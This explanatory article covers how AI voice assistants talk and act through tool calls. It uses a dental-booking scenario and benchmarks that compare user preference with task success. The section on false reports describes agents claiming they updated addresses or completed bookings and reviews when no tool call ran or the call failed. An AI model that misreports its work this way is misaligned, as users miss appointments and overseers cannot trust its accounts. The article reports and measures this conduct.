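# Why AI assistants speak more reliably than they act

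## How an assistant talks and how it acts

An AI assistant is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, in writing or aloud, and carries out tasks for them. Someone can ask it what a word means, or ask it to book a table or cancel an order. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Each is built around a large language model, a neural network that learned the patterns of language from a very large body of text. Conventional software connects the model to calendars, shops, files and telephone lines.

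People judge an assistant mostly by how it talks, because they observe that directly. Its actions happen in a database or on a company's server, and a caller often knows about them only because the assistant mentions them.

### Producing text one piece at a time

A language model takes in a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. The text reaches it as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a probability. The software around it picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on a text that is now one token longer. In the basic method, a reply of a hundred tokens takes a hundred rounds. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

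$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the text so far is a transcript of a phone call with a dental clinic, ending with the words "Your appointment is on". The model might give "Tuesday" a probability of 0.6 and "Wednesday" 0.2 (the numbers are made up). These probabilities depend on the conversation and on patterns in the training text. Including the clinic's diary in the conversation can change them, but the model can still produce a day of the week without it, and the sentence will read just as well.

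The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the network learns these patterns from billions or trillions of examples, as an algorithm adjusts the strength of its connections when it makes mistakes. Further training steers the model towards replies that people prefer and, where a program can check the answer, towards correct ones. This training produces fluent language, which sounds natural and fits the conversation whether or not it is true or leads to the right result. Many current models also write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce these notes token by token, just as they do the answer.

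### Adding a voice

In a cascaded system, the older way to make a language model speak, speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a text model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked like this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that information could disappear between the models and that replies came slowly. Transcription usually removes tone of voice, for instance, along with any chance to check a doubtful word against the sound. If the recogniser mishears "BD" in a caller's member number as "BT", the text model receives only the wrong letters.

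In return, engineers get a transcript. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Text to Voice* that this makes it easier to tell whether a failure began with mishearing the user, choosing the wrong tool or getting the details of the request wrong. They also note that cascades can use strong text models.

An audio-native model takes in and produces speech directly, without a separate transcription step. It depends on an audio tokenizer, which turns sound into a sequence of units, and the model learns to continue that sequence much as a text model continues a sentence. *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026) emphasises the tokenizer's central role. The model can also go straight from the caller's voice to requesting a tool.

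The label describes how a model is built better than how it behaves, though. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with cascades built on matching language models. One model, Ultravox, was almost indistinguishable from its cascade, while another, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently. Both models relied on internal text-like representations to reach their decisions, and they kept information about how the words were spoken but didn't use it.

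Early single-model voice assistants waited for a silence before they replied. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. One model keeps the conversation going and passes anything that needs a search, longer reasoning or more complex work to a second model in the background. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how the audio travels on its own fast path, so that a slow tool delays only its own result. A caller can therefore have a smooth conversation while a booking is still pending.

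### A booking at the dentist's

A telephone call to book a dental appointment illustrates how an assistant acts. The call is a scenario from the Speech Agent Arena, a test in which paid participants attempt the same spoken task with two unidentified voice systems and choose the conversation they preferred. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, keeps the details of its other scenarios private so that developers cannot fit their models to them (*Announcing the Speech Agent Arena*, 2026). Its *Speech Agent Arena Overview* gives both sides of the dental booking.

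The participant plays Joanne Mitchell, a new patient who wants a first check-up. She has a card with instructions to give her member number, BD 4471 92, and ask for Tuesday at 9:30. She can only do mornings this week. If someone else has that slot, she should take the earliest available morning, and she should have the day and time read back to her. The model plays Alex, the receptionist at Brightwater Dental. It has written instructions to confirm a new patient's registration before booking, never to double-book, and to call a tool before stating any fact the tool could supply.

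The model can use the clinic's diary only through a scaffold, the software that offers it tools, runs its calls and returns the results. Before the conversation starts, the scaffold adds a description of each tool to the text that the model receives. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a description contains the tool's name, an explanation of when and how to use it, and a schema, which sets out the details a call may contain, called arguments, and their form. The receptionist has six tools, including `check_availability`, which accepts a date, and `book_slot`, which requires a slot and a name and can also take a phone number. The model receives the tools' descriptions and the results of its calls, but never the programs behind the tools.

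Joanne gives her number. The model could now produce a friendly sentence, but the right continuation is a tool call, a structured request for other software to carry out:

`get_account_details({"member_number": "BD 4471 92"})`

The model generates this line by the same process that generates a greeting. In the raw format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, a tool call looks only slightly different from an answer to the user. The top of a call names a tool as the recipient, the body holds the arguments, and a special marker ends the message. A finished answer ends with a different marker. The surrounding software stops generating text at either marker, but after a call it also has to run the tool.

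The model only writes a line of text, and nothing happens at the clinic unless software picks that line up. The scaffold carries out the action. It reads the function name and arguments, looks for Joanne's record and collects what it finds. It can also reject the request. In OpenAI's description of GPT-Live, the developer's application checks permissions, obtains any confirmation a task requires and runs the functions that reach the company's systems.

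The scaffold then adds the result to the conversation, again as text. An identifier ties each result to its call, which matters when a model makes several at once. In the 2025 article *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility*, Meijer describes a model that is asked for 1+2 and calls a calculator. The calculator returns 3 under the same identifier, and the model reports 3. A result influences the next tokens, as everything else in the text does, but it does not determine them. In another of Meijer's examples, the calculator returned 0 and the model still answered 3. The model was right about the sum, but an assistant that overrode a clinic's diary in the same way would be inventing appointments.

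After receiving the result, the model generates again. It may write another call, a question for Joanne or a final answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a loop that repeats as long as the model keeps requesting tools. An agent is a model that runs in such a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next.

Here is how the booking might go on a Monday when the clinic has no free slot on Tuesday morning. The example uses the Arena's tools, and the results are illustrative.

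| Tool call | Result | Effect on the clinic's records |
|---|---|---|
| `get_account_details`, with member number BD 4471 92 | Joanne Mitchell, registered | None: it reads |
| `check_availability`, with Tuesday | Free at 1:00 pm and 3:30 pm | None: it reads |
| `check_availability`, with Wednesday | Free at 8:30 am and 11:00 am | None: it reads |
| `book_slot`, with Wednesday 8:30 am and Joanne Mitchell | Booked | **Changes state: the appointment now exists** |

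The first three calls change nothing at the clinic. If the model looks up the wrong day, it can look again, which takes a few seconds. The fourth call is a state-changing action, meaning that it alters something outside the conversation. Once it has run, no other patient can book Wednesday at 8:30, and a mistake stays in the diary until somebody notices and corrects it.

A tool call that only reads data can look almost the same as one that changes it, because a model writes both as a name followed by some arguments. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* describes an appointment assistant whose sample availability check returns one field showing that the Friday slot is available and another showing that it has not been booked. A model that confused the two would tell the caller that an appointment had been made when it had only found an open slot.

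Besides `book_slot`, `save_customer_details` also writes data. The receptionist has instructions to use it to store the caller's details as it collects them, and a wrong phone number would also remain on record after the conversation. The remaining two tools pass a request to a supervisor and end the call. But Joanne rang for the appointment. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* treats lookups as supporting tool calls and scores success by the final tool call or calls that complete the task.

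### How a good conversation can end in a bad booking

Why, then, can a system that handles the conversation well still book the wrong slot, or none?

The loop can produce both outcomes. No booking is made if the model skips the last call and writes "You're all set for Wednesday at 8:30". That sentence is a very likely continuation after several minutes of talk about appointments, and the model can generate it without booking anything. Joanne hears the read-back she asked for and hangs up content. Similarly, OpenAI warns developers that a spoken goodbye leaves the line open unless something also runs the tool that disconnects it.

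The second row of the table shows a wrong slot. The earliest free time on the list is Tuesday at 1:00 pm, and a model that has lost track of "only mornings" may book it. "Tuesday 1:00 pm" is valid under the schema for `book_slot`, which requires the slot to be text. The clinic's software also accepts the booking because the slot is free, so the mistake can be recognized only from the conversation.

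Callers also change their minds mid-sentence. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation* describes a test case in which a customer asks a restaurant for a table on August 7, then apologises and changes the date to August 6. The assistant must make exactly one reservation, for August 6, and confirm it only after the tool has succeeded. In another test case, the caller only asks whether a table is free, and the assistant fails if it reserves one, even if it speaks politely.

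An assistant has more room for error in conversation than in these records. It can greet Joanne or tell her that Tuesday morning is full in many acceptable ways, and if it words something clumsily, she can ask again. But the `slot` argument has only one acceptable value on this Monday, and Joanne can't object to a wrong one because she never sees it. This is why OpenAI's *Voice agents* advises developers of a booking assistant to check which appointment the system saved as well as listen to the confirmation.

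Older voice assistants had the opposite weakness. They matched each command to a fixed routine, so they talked stiffly but set timers dependably. The user had to say something the routine recognised. Such rules handle a plain "yes" badly because, as OpenAI points out, it may confirm a slot, acknowledge a question or refer back to an earlier suggestion. A language model can use the rest of the conversation to work out what the "yes" means, but it also has to choose the tool and fill in the arguments, which the fixed routine used to do.

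## Sounding right and getting the task done

A listener can judge an assistant's fluency from the conversation alone. Task success depends on something the listener can't hear: whether the records outside the conversation end up as they should, with everything the user asked for done and nothing else changed. Suppose an assistant makes $n$ attempts at a task. Let $s_i$ be the state of the records after attempt $i$, and $G$ the set of states that count as correct. Then

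$$\text{task success rate}=\frac{\text{number of attempts with } s_i\in G}{n}$$

This formula leaves out the assistant's words, so fluency is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The receptionist from the dental call fails if it chats pleasantly with Joanne but books Tuesday at 1:00 pm, and succeeds if it books Wednesday at 8:30, even if it talks over her twice and stresses the wrong words.

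### Checking the records

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. End-state grading judges a task by that outcome. For example, the grader in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, checks whether an order exists, because a confirmation page can appear without one.

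This works well for bookings because there is little to compare. On the Monday in the example, $G$ contains one diary entry, for Joanne Mitchell on Wednesday at 8:30 am, which a short program can check. A reply has no single correct wording, so developers usually have human raters or another language model with written criteria judge it.

End-state grading doesn't assess the steps an agent took, so an agent that looks up Thursday by mistake and then corrects itself gets full marks. It also doesn't assess what the agent told the user. If the receptionist books Wednesday but reads back Thursday, the diary is right but Joanne still misses her appointment. τ-Voice, a benchmark of simulated customer-service calls, therefore also checks the agent's statements in some tasks.

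Test designers can also get $G$ wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed because its result was better for the customer than the designers had foreseen. Anthropic advises using tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and writing out one solution that passes. A dental booking easily meets that standard, but a request to "sort out my travel" wouldn't.

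### Passing for a person

Researchers have tested fluency mostly by asking people to tell a machine from a human. Passing as human is harder than speaking fluently, because an assistant can speak naturally and still be obviously a machine.

Language models can now pass as human in written conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people exchange messages with a human and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which suggests that most judges were paying attention. In a repeat with fifteen-minute conversations, judges picked GPT-5 with the same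 persona 59% of the time.

The judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the language. These findings support Jones and Bergen's suggestion that the test measures how humanlike a system seems more than how intelligent it is.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, a language with less training data and everyday speech that differs markedly from the written standard. They gave the model the same description of the game that the human players received and let it write its own role instructions. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Judges who relied on language did worst, largely because they took colloquial Finnish for a sign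 of a human author. The games were too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, but the study found no easy way to identify it.

Recorded speech is almost as convincing. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played single sentences to listeners in October 2024. In their last experiment, 50 people heard 40 human voices, 40 clones of those voices and 40 synthetic voices that copied nobody in particular. They judged 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices to be human. The researchers removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, so listeners had fewer clues than they would on a telephone call.

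Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that people recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. Speech synthesis can increasingly reproduce pauses, hesitations and changes of tone, so listening for them may not help much now. Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) listened for these cues in 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and on average did worse than chance.

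*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), a much larger study, found less uniform results. It collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game, covering 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fake clips, almost the same as in a 2021 study, though only 61.3% of those from commercial systems. But they recognised only 64.1% of real recordings as real, down from 72.7% in the earlier study. The players chose to take part and learned the answer after each clip, so they were probably more suspicious than an ordinary caller.

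Holding a conversation is harder than reading a sentence aloud. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 28 people recorded short spoken conversations with nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other people then listened and decided whether the second speaker was human. Depending on the system, they judged the speaker to be human in 7% to 31% of conversations, compared with 87% of the English conversations between two people and 70% of the Chinese ones. The systems scored close to humans on logic and on remembering what had been said, but their mechanical rhythm, weak or misplaced stress, and lack of an "um" or a breath revealed that they were machines.

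Li and colleagues finished collecting those judgments in September 2025, before the current generation of voice systems. Newer systems are very good at least at the mechanics of conversation. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* includes a test of whether a system waits through a pause, takes its turn promptly, responds to an interruption and keeps talking when the listener murmurs "mm-hmm". In early December 2026, StepAudio 3 Realtime scored 98.9% on it, compared with 61.0% for Moshi, an early full-duplex model.

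### Two calls and a vote

In all of these studies, the machine only had to talk. The Speech Agent Arena, the source of the dental call, has participants vote between two live calls and also checks the systems' actions. In 15 of its 35 scenarios, the system must use tools, for example to order two different pizzas and a side for less than $45 with delivery. The other 20 require only facts already in the system's instructions, such as a swimming pool's Sunday hours.

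Artificial Analysis turns the votes into Elo ratings, a scale familiar from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that a participant would prefer system A to system B:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings mean an even chance. GPT-Realtime-1.5 anchors the scale at 1000.

Artificial Analysis checks the task separately. A language model first reads the transcript to see whether the participant stuck to the scenario, and Artificial Analysis discards the call if not. A second check compares the log of tool calls with what the caller finally asked for. The system passes if it made every final tool call the task needed, with the right arguments, and no extra ones. Dates, times, quantities and addresses have to match. The rules are less strict about a surname the caller never spelled out, or a failed attempt that the system then corrected.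 But a tool call with the wrong arguments fails even if the software accepted it.

This method grades the calls that change the records rather than the records themselves. For a task as short as a dental booking, grading either should nearly always give the same result.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* listed 21 systems. Participants most preferred Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal, which had an Elo of 1046 but completed only 74.6% of its tasks (95% confidence interval 69.4% to 79.2%). SpaceXAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 High ranked ninth in preference, with an Elo of 908, and completed 94.7% (91.5% to 96.8%). By the Elo formula, a participant would choose the Gemini system over the Grok one about 69% of the time, even though the Gemini system failed almost five times as often.

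This wasn't a contest between audio-native models and cascades. ElevenLabs' cascaded system came fifth for preference and third for task success, at 90.5%.

The rankings of the 21 systems on the two measures have a rank correlation of 0.29, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation is weak partly because a caller may not know that a task has failed. When Artificial Analysis launched the Arena in August, it noted that in some conversations the system sounds as though it has done the task when the necessary tool call has failed.

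An Elo rating covers the whole conversation, though, not just how natural the speech sounds, and the headline figure includes the twenty scenarios without tools. Artificial Analysis found that the systems people liked tended to answer quickly, sound natural and produce fewer audio glitches. Some participants presumably also voted against a system that had plainly failed to do what they asked, in which case the rating also reflects task success a little.

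By early December the table had changed a good deal. This selection is from Artificial Analysis, which also tests the systems on spoken reasoning questions. "Minimal" and "High" are settings for how much a model reasons before it speaks.

| System | Preference (Elo) | Task success | Spoken reasoning | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal | 1078 | 74.1% | 71.3% | 72.3% |
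| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live High | 1063 | 73.1% | 96.6% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1063 | 94.6% | 91.7% | 96.1% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1062 | 94.8% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 1051 | 93.0% | 99.5% | not listed |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 1001 | 90.2% | 89.0% | 97.3% |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 844 | 87.4% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime | 816 | 29.5% | 59.0% | not listed |

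The turn-taking scores are another reason not to equate preference with natural conversation. The system people prefer most has one of the lower scores, while Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus has a nearly perfect score but people don't much like it.

Across the 25 systems that now have both ratings, the rank correlation between preference and task success is about 0.42, but it rises to 0.68 without the two settings of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. In most of the table, then, the systems people prefer also tend to get the task done, but the exceptions include the system at the top.

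*A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)*, by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, reports a stronger pattern, that among 20 voice systems, those that were better at completing tasks tended to give callers a worse experience. This tradeoff, if it was ever a real constraint, looks temporary. Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 both complete nearly 95% of their tasks and are within 16 points of the top preference score, a gap at which the formula predicts that people would prefer the leader only slightly more than half the time.

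### Whether action just faces a stricter test

There is a reasonable objection to comparing speech with action at all, which is that people mark them differently. It goes like this:

1. People accept a spoken reply if it is good enough, and a great many replies are.
2. A grader accepts a booking only if every important detail is right.
3. A system that is equally good at talking and acting will therefore pass more often when it talks.
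4. So a gap between the two pass rates doesn't show that the system is worse at acting.

For example, suppose a model makes the best choice nine times in ten, whether it is choosing a phrase or an appointment. If listeners accept half of its poorer phrases, but every poorer booking counts as a failure, it succeeds 95% of the time when it talks and 90% of the time when it books. It would seem half as likely to fail when it talks, though it is equally skilled at both.

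The reasoning is sound. The first premise is true of fluency, which more or less means speaking well enough. The second needs a small correction, because the Arena's rules allow differences that don't affect the result. Still, the argument may not explain the actual gap, and one way to test it is to grade speech strictly too.

Fluent speech then does much worse. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, has a test of spoken dialogue that covers things like remembering earlier instructions and staying consistent. In May 2026 the best system it had tested, GPT-Realtime-2, met every criterion in 48.45% of conversations, as *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports. The most preferred system in the Arena gets 71.3% of the spoken reasoning questions right. These are questions with a single correct answer, such as whether someone who takes ten steps, turns around, and then takes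 four steps and another six is back at the start. (They are.)

That 71.3% is slightly below the same system's task success rate. Of the 25 systems with both scores in the December table, 16 do better on the questions and nine on the tasks. Logic puzzles and pizza orders aren't equally difficult, so these scores can't establish that the systems are equally competent at both. But they do remove most of the evidence for a special weakness in acting, at least on errands this short. Much of the gap between speaking and acting is really a gap between sounding right and being right, which also occurs within speech.

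The objection explains less about the differences between systems. In September the Gemini and Grok systems ran through the same scenarios under the same marking rules, so a strict standard can't be the reason that one failed nearly five times as often as the other.

A looser standard for action wouldn't be fairer, either. If the receptionist books Joanne for Tuesday afternoon when she can only do mornings, the booking is only a few hours off, but she has no usable appointment and the clinic has reserved a slot for someone who can't come. The standard is exact because the caller needs it to be, and it would apply equally to a human receptionist. The objection may correctly explain why a fluent assistant disappoints people, but it gives them no reason to trust its bookings more.

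The same reasoning applies to some answers that involve no tool and change no record. A family told the wrong Sunday hours for the swimming pool will still find the doors locked. The Arena's task success rate excludes such conversations, so a wrong answer in one of them counts against a system only if the caller notices the error before voting.

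## What has to be right in a single tool call, and how models learn it

Even the one call that books Joanne's appointment can go wrong in several ways. Before making the call, the model has to decide whether to use a tool, choose one, fill in the arguments, and notice if it should ask the caller something first. Afterwards, it has to understand the result and tell the caller truthfully what happened.

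Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *PluginEval*, describe the part before the call as three decisions. Let $q$ be the request and $t$ a tool:

$$f_1(q)\in\{0,1\},\qquad f_2(q,t)\in\{0,1\},\qquad f_3(q,t)\in\Theta_t\cup\{\bot\}$$

The first decision is whether the request needs any tool, and the second is whether this tool can do what the caller wants. The third produces either a set of arguments from $\Theta_t$, everything the tool's schema allows, or the symbol $\bot$, which means that the request leaves out something the tool call needs. A receptionist that reaches $\bot$ should ask the caller for the missing information. The order matters because correct arguments don't help if the tool is wrong.

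| What has to be right | How it can fail at the dentist's |
|---|---|
| Whether to call | Joanne asks if Tuesday at 9:30 is free, and the model says yes without looking |
| Which tool | The model stores her details with `save_customer_details` and never runs `book_slot` |
| Which arguments | It books Tuesday at 1:00 pm, though she can only do mornings |
| Whether to ask first | On a Monday, a caller wants "next Wednesday", and the model picks a date without asking which Wednesday she means |
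| Reading the result | `book_slot` returns an error because another patient has just taken the slot, and the model carries on as if it had worked |
| Reporting the result | The booking is right, but the model also promises a text reminder, which none of its tools can send |

If a model got each of these right 97% of the time (a hypothetical figure), independently of the others, it would get all six right only 83% of the time.

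The first two rows sometimes overlap. Suppose Joanne's husband rings to move his appointment. The receptionist has no tool for moving one, but `book_slot` takes a time and a name, and he has given both. A model that books the new time leaves him with two appointments. It should pass him to a supervisor instead. *T-Lens* (2026), a study of how to hold back such tool calls, counts a call as inappropriate when no offered tool serves the request, even if the call is well formed. It also cites a test that traces these mistakes to tools whose arguments happen to fit a request they can't serve.

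### Valid calls with wrong dates

A model can also spoil a call with a missing bracket or a misspelt argument name. Constrained decoding prevents this. The model computes a probability for every token as usual, but a program that knows the schema works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then scales up the rest so that they add to one. If $V$ is the set of tokens the schema allows at this point, the new probability of an allowed token is

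$$P'(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{v\in V}P(v\mid x_{<t})}$$

Suppose the model is filling in the `slot` argument and gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.5, "Wednesday" 0.3, and a line break, which the format forbids there, 0.2. The program removes the line break, so "Tuesday" rises to 0.625 and "Wednesday" to 0.375. The call is certain to be well formed, but the ratio between the probabilities of "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" is unchanged.

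A developer can tighten the schema to require a date in a fixed format, or to allow only the slots that are free at that moment, which would rule out a booking at a time that doesn't exist. But even that schema would accept Tuesday at 1:00 pm, unless another program had already worked out from the conversation that Joanne needs a morning slot.

Forcing a call into the required form can even make its content worse. If `book_slot` required a phone number and Joanne hadn't given one, a model that had begun the call could not leave the field out and would probably make up a plausible number. The model needs to be able to ask for missing information instead of calling, and it has to do so before it starts the call.

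Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that a valid form does little to guarantee a correct call. They built their test by generating calls automatically and then checking them. When they removed the check on a call's content but still checked that it fit the schema and ran, the rate of false positives rose from 0% to 78%. They also tested five models, and all five got dates or times wrong more often than any other kind of argument. These errors made the call wrong in 8% to 10% of the requests that needed a tool.

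### "I've updated your shipping address"

The last two rows of the table concern what happens after the tool call, or after the model should have made one. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer-service call in which the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call. The researchers traced 12 of the 91 failed customer-service calls they examined to an agent's hallucination, a statement or action with no basis in the facts.

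*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of business software tasks, separates two forms of this error. An agent may claim to have taken an action that isn't in the record, as the one with the shipping address did. Or it may claim success despite evidence of failure, like a receptionist that receives "slot taken" and tells Joanne she is booked.

The sentence about the address is likely for the same reason as the receptionist's "You're all set." A polite clerk would say it next, and it follows the request just as naturally whether or not a tool call came first. Ordinary transcripts may encourage models to confirm changes they haven't made. When a human clerk changes an address, the clerk types it into another window, and the transcript contains only the conversation. A model trained on such transcripts therefore learns from text in which the confirmation comes straight after the request. Nobody has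 measured how much this contributes, but it would explain why developers have to train a model to make the confirmation depend on a tool's result.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that instructing Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to reason before acting reduced its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model said it intended to call a tool but never produced a valid call.

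Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how common false reports are in longer conversations. Advani compared the agent's closing message with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated written customer-service conversations, conducted by eight models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents falsely claimed success in 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones. The rate varied greatly between models. GPT-5.2 made such claims in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, although Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes long reasoning notes before it answers. In those notes, it tended to reason that the action must have succeeded, without checking.

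These percentages cover only failures, but a customer wants to know how far to trust an agent that says it has finished. Advani's counts allow a rough estimate. If every successful airline or retail conversation ended with a claim of success, about 12% of all such claims were false. The share is higher if some successes ended without such a claim. Since 22% of the conversations failed overall, a claim of success reduced the customer's risk of failure, but by less than half.

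In a third domain, telecoms, agents made false claims in only 3% of failures. The simulated customer in that domain could independently check the state of the phone or account. Advani suggests that independent checking suppresses false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because one domain with 15 cases is not enough to establish it.

Agents that review or write software also overstate unfinished work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents can also misreport work they actually did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that changed a form and its underlying code,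 then reported "All changes are in place" although those changes didn't cover what the task required.

### How often models get one call right

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known test of tool calls in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. The test parses each call into a tree of its parts and compares the tree with a reference, so it can score a call without running the function. The researchers found that the best models already excelled at single-turn calls but still had difficulty with memory and long tasks.

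More recent scores look surprisingly low given that verdict. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks from the fourth version of BFCL. With calls in the usual JSON format, the models got between 66.7% and 86.4% right. Newer models weren't better. GPT-4o, from November 2024, scored 81.9%, while GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the newest tested, scored 72.2%.

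Tool calling has not necessarily become worse. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.8% on the same tasks when it wrote its calls as a short Python script, so it could work out more of the right calls than its JSON score suggests. The marking is also unreliable. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 200 BFCL results from another model and disagreed with 40 of the official verdicts. *Switchcraft* (2026) gives examples of correct calls that BFCL rejects because its checker misreads nested lists. With errors of this size, a score in the eighties may be near the highest that BFCL can reliably measure.

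PluginEval is harder, and its breakdown is more informative. It has 3,000 requests in Chinese, of which 2,500 need a tool and 500 seem to need one but don't. A request that needs several calls counts as correct only if every call is correct.

| Model | Fully correct | Missed a needed call | Wrong arguments | Called a tool when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 14% | 18% | 29% |
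| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 18% | 17% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 18% | 19% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 55% | 24% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 34% | 17% | 33% |

The first three columns cover the requests that needed a tool, and the last covers those that didn't. A single accuracy score would not have shown that GPT-5.4 filled in arguments as well as any of the other models but was the worst at deciding when to call a tool.

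These figures depend heavily on the mix of requests. On easy requests, which include all the information needed for the call, the models got between 74.5% and 93.9% fully right. On hard requests, which require at least two steps of inference, no model got more than 10.8% fully right.

So single calls are close to solved when the request is clear, the right tool is on the list, and the caller has stated the values. Models are even more reliable at the mechanics of writing calls. When Patel and colleagues asked 14 models for between 7 and 48 separate calls at once, 10 of them never left one out. Claude Sonnet 5 reached about 70 before it began to leave some out. The best voice systems in the Speech Agent Arena complete nearly 95% of their short errands, which is consistent with these results.

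Vague requests remain much harder. Confetti is a test built from conversations between users and agents, and it scores each tool call against the turns before it. When Laskar and colleagues ran it in writing, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 75.9% and Qwen3-Omni scored 62.2%. After they had language models reword the users' requests more vaguely, the scores fell to 61.0% and 37.6%. Some of these drops may be unfair to the models, because a good assistant would respond to a very vague request with a question, which this version of the test doesn't reward. *Switchcraft* reports that Confetti also has faulty reference answers. These affect both versions of a request.

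### Knowing when not to call

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests this decision. For each request, the model has to choose whether to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that its tools can't help. The leading models of the time had considerable room for improvement.

Some models still often fail to recognise when a request doesn't need a tool. When Laskar and colleagues tested models on a spoken version of When2Call, Qwen3-Omni recognised 92.7% of the cases that needed a tool but only 43.9% of those that didn't. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was more balanced, at 85.2% and 73.1%. A test that contained only requests needing a tool would have wrongly ranked Qwen3-Omni above GPT-Realtime-1.5. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys such tests and describes MultiCAT-Bench, which avoids this problem by counting a correct decision to make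 no call as a success.

Telling a model to use its tools sparingly doesn't teach it which calls to leave out. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, such instructions reduced calls on easy and hard tasks alike, including hard tasks where the model needed the tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that seven models called tools they didn't need and skipped ones that would have helped.

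The same study trained a small program to read the models' internal activity and predict whether they needed a tool. For most models and tools, the program predicted this better than the models did when asked. So the models often contained the relevant information but didn't use it to make the right decision. If that holds for newer systems, part of this weakness may be relatively easy to fix, because the developer wouldn't have to retrain the model.

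### Long lists of tools and bad instructions

A dental receptionist with six tools has an easy choice, but a general assistant might have a hundred or more, and their descriptions all take up space in the text the model reads. Patel and colleagues added irrelevant tools until each model had 128 descriptions to read. Accuracy fell by only 2.3% on average, which is less than one extra failure per model, since there were just 31 tasks.

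But the added tools came from unrelated fields, and a model can easily ignore a weather service when it has to book a dentist appointment. Near misses are harder, such as the requests in PluginEval that resemble what a tool does or fall just outside its abilities. When Xu and colleagues reduced the share of medium and hard requests, GPT-5.4's rate of unwanted calls dropped from 33% to 4%. Unwanted calls are therefore a bigger concern for a developer with many similar tools than for one with many different tools.

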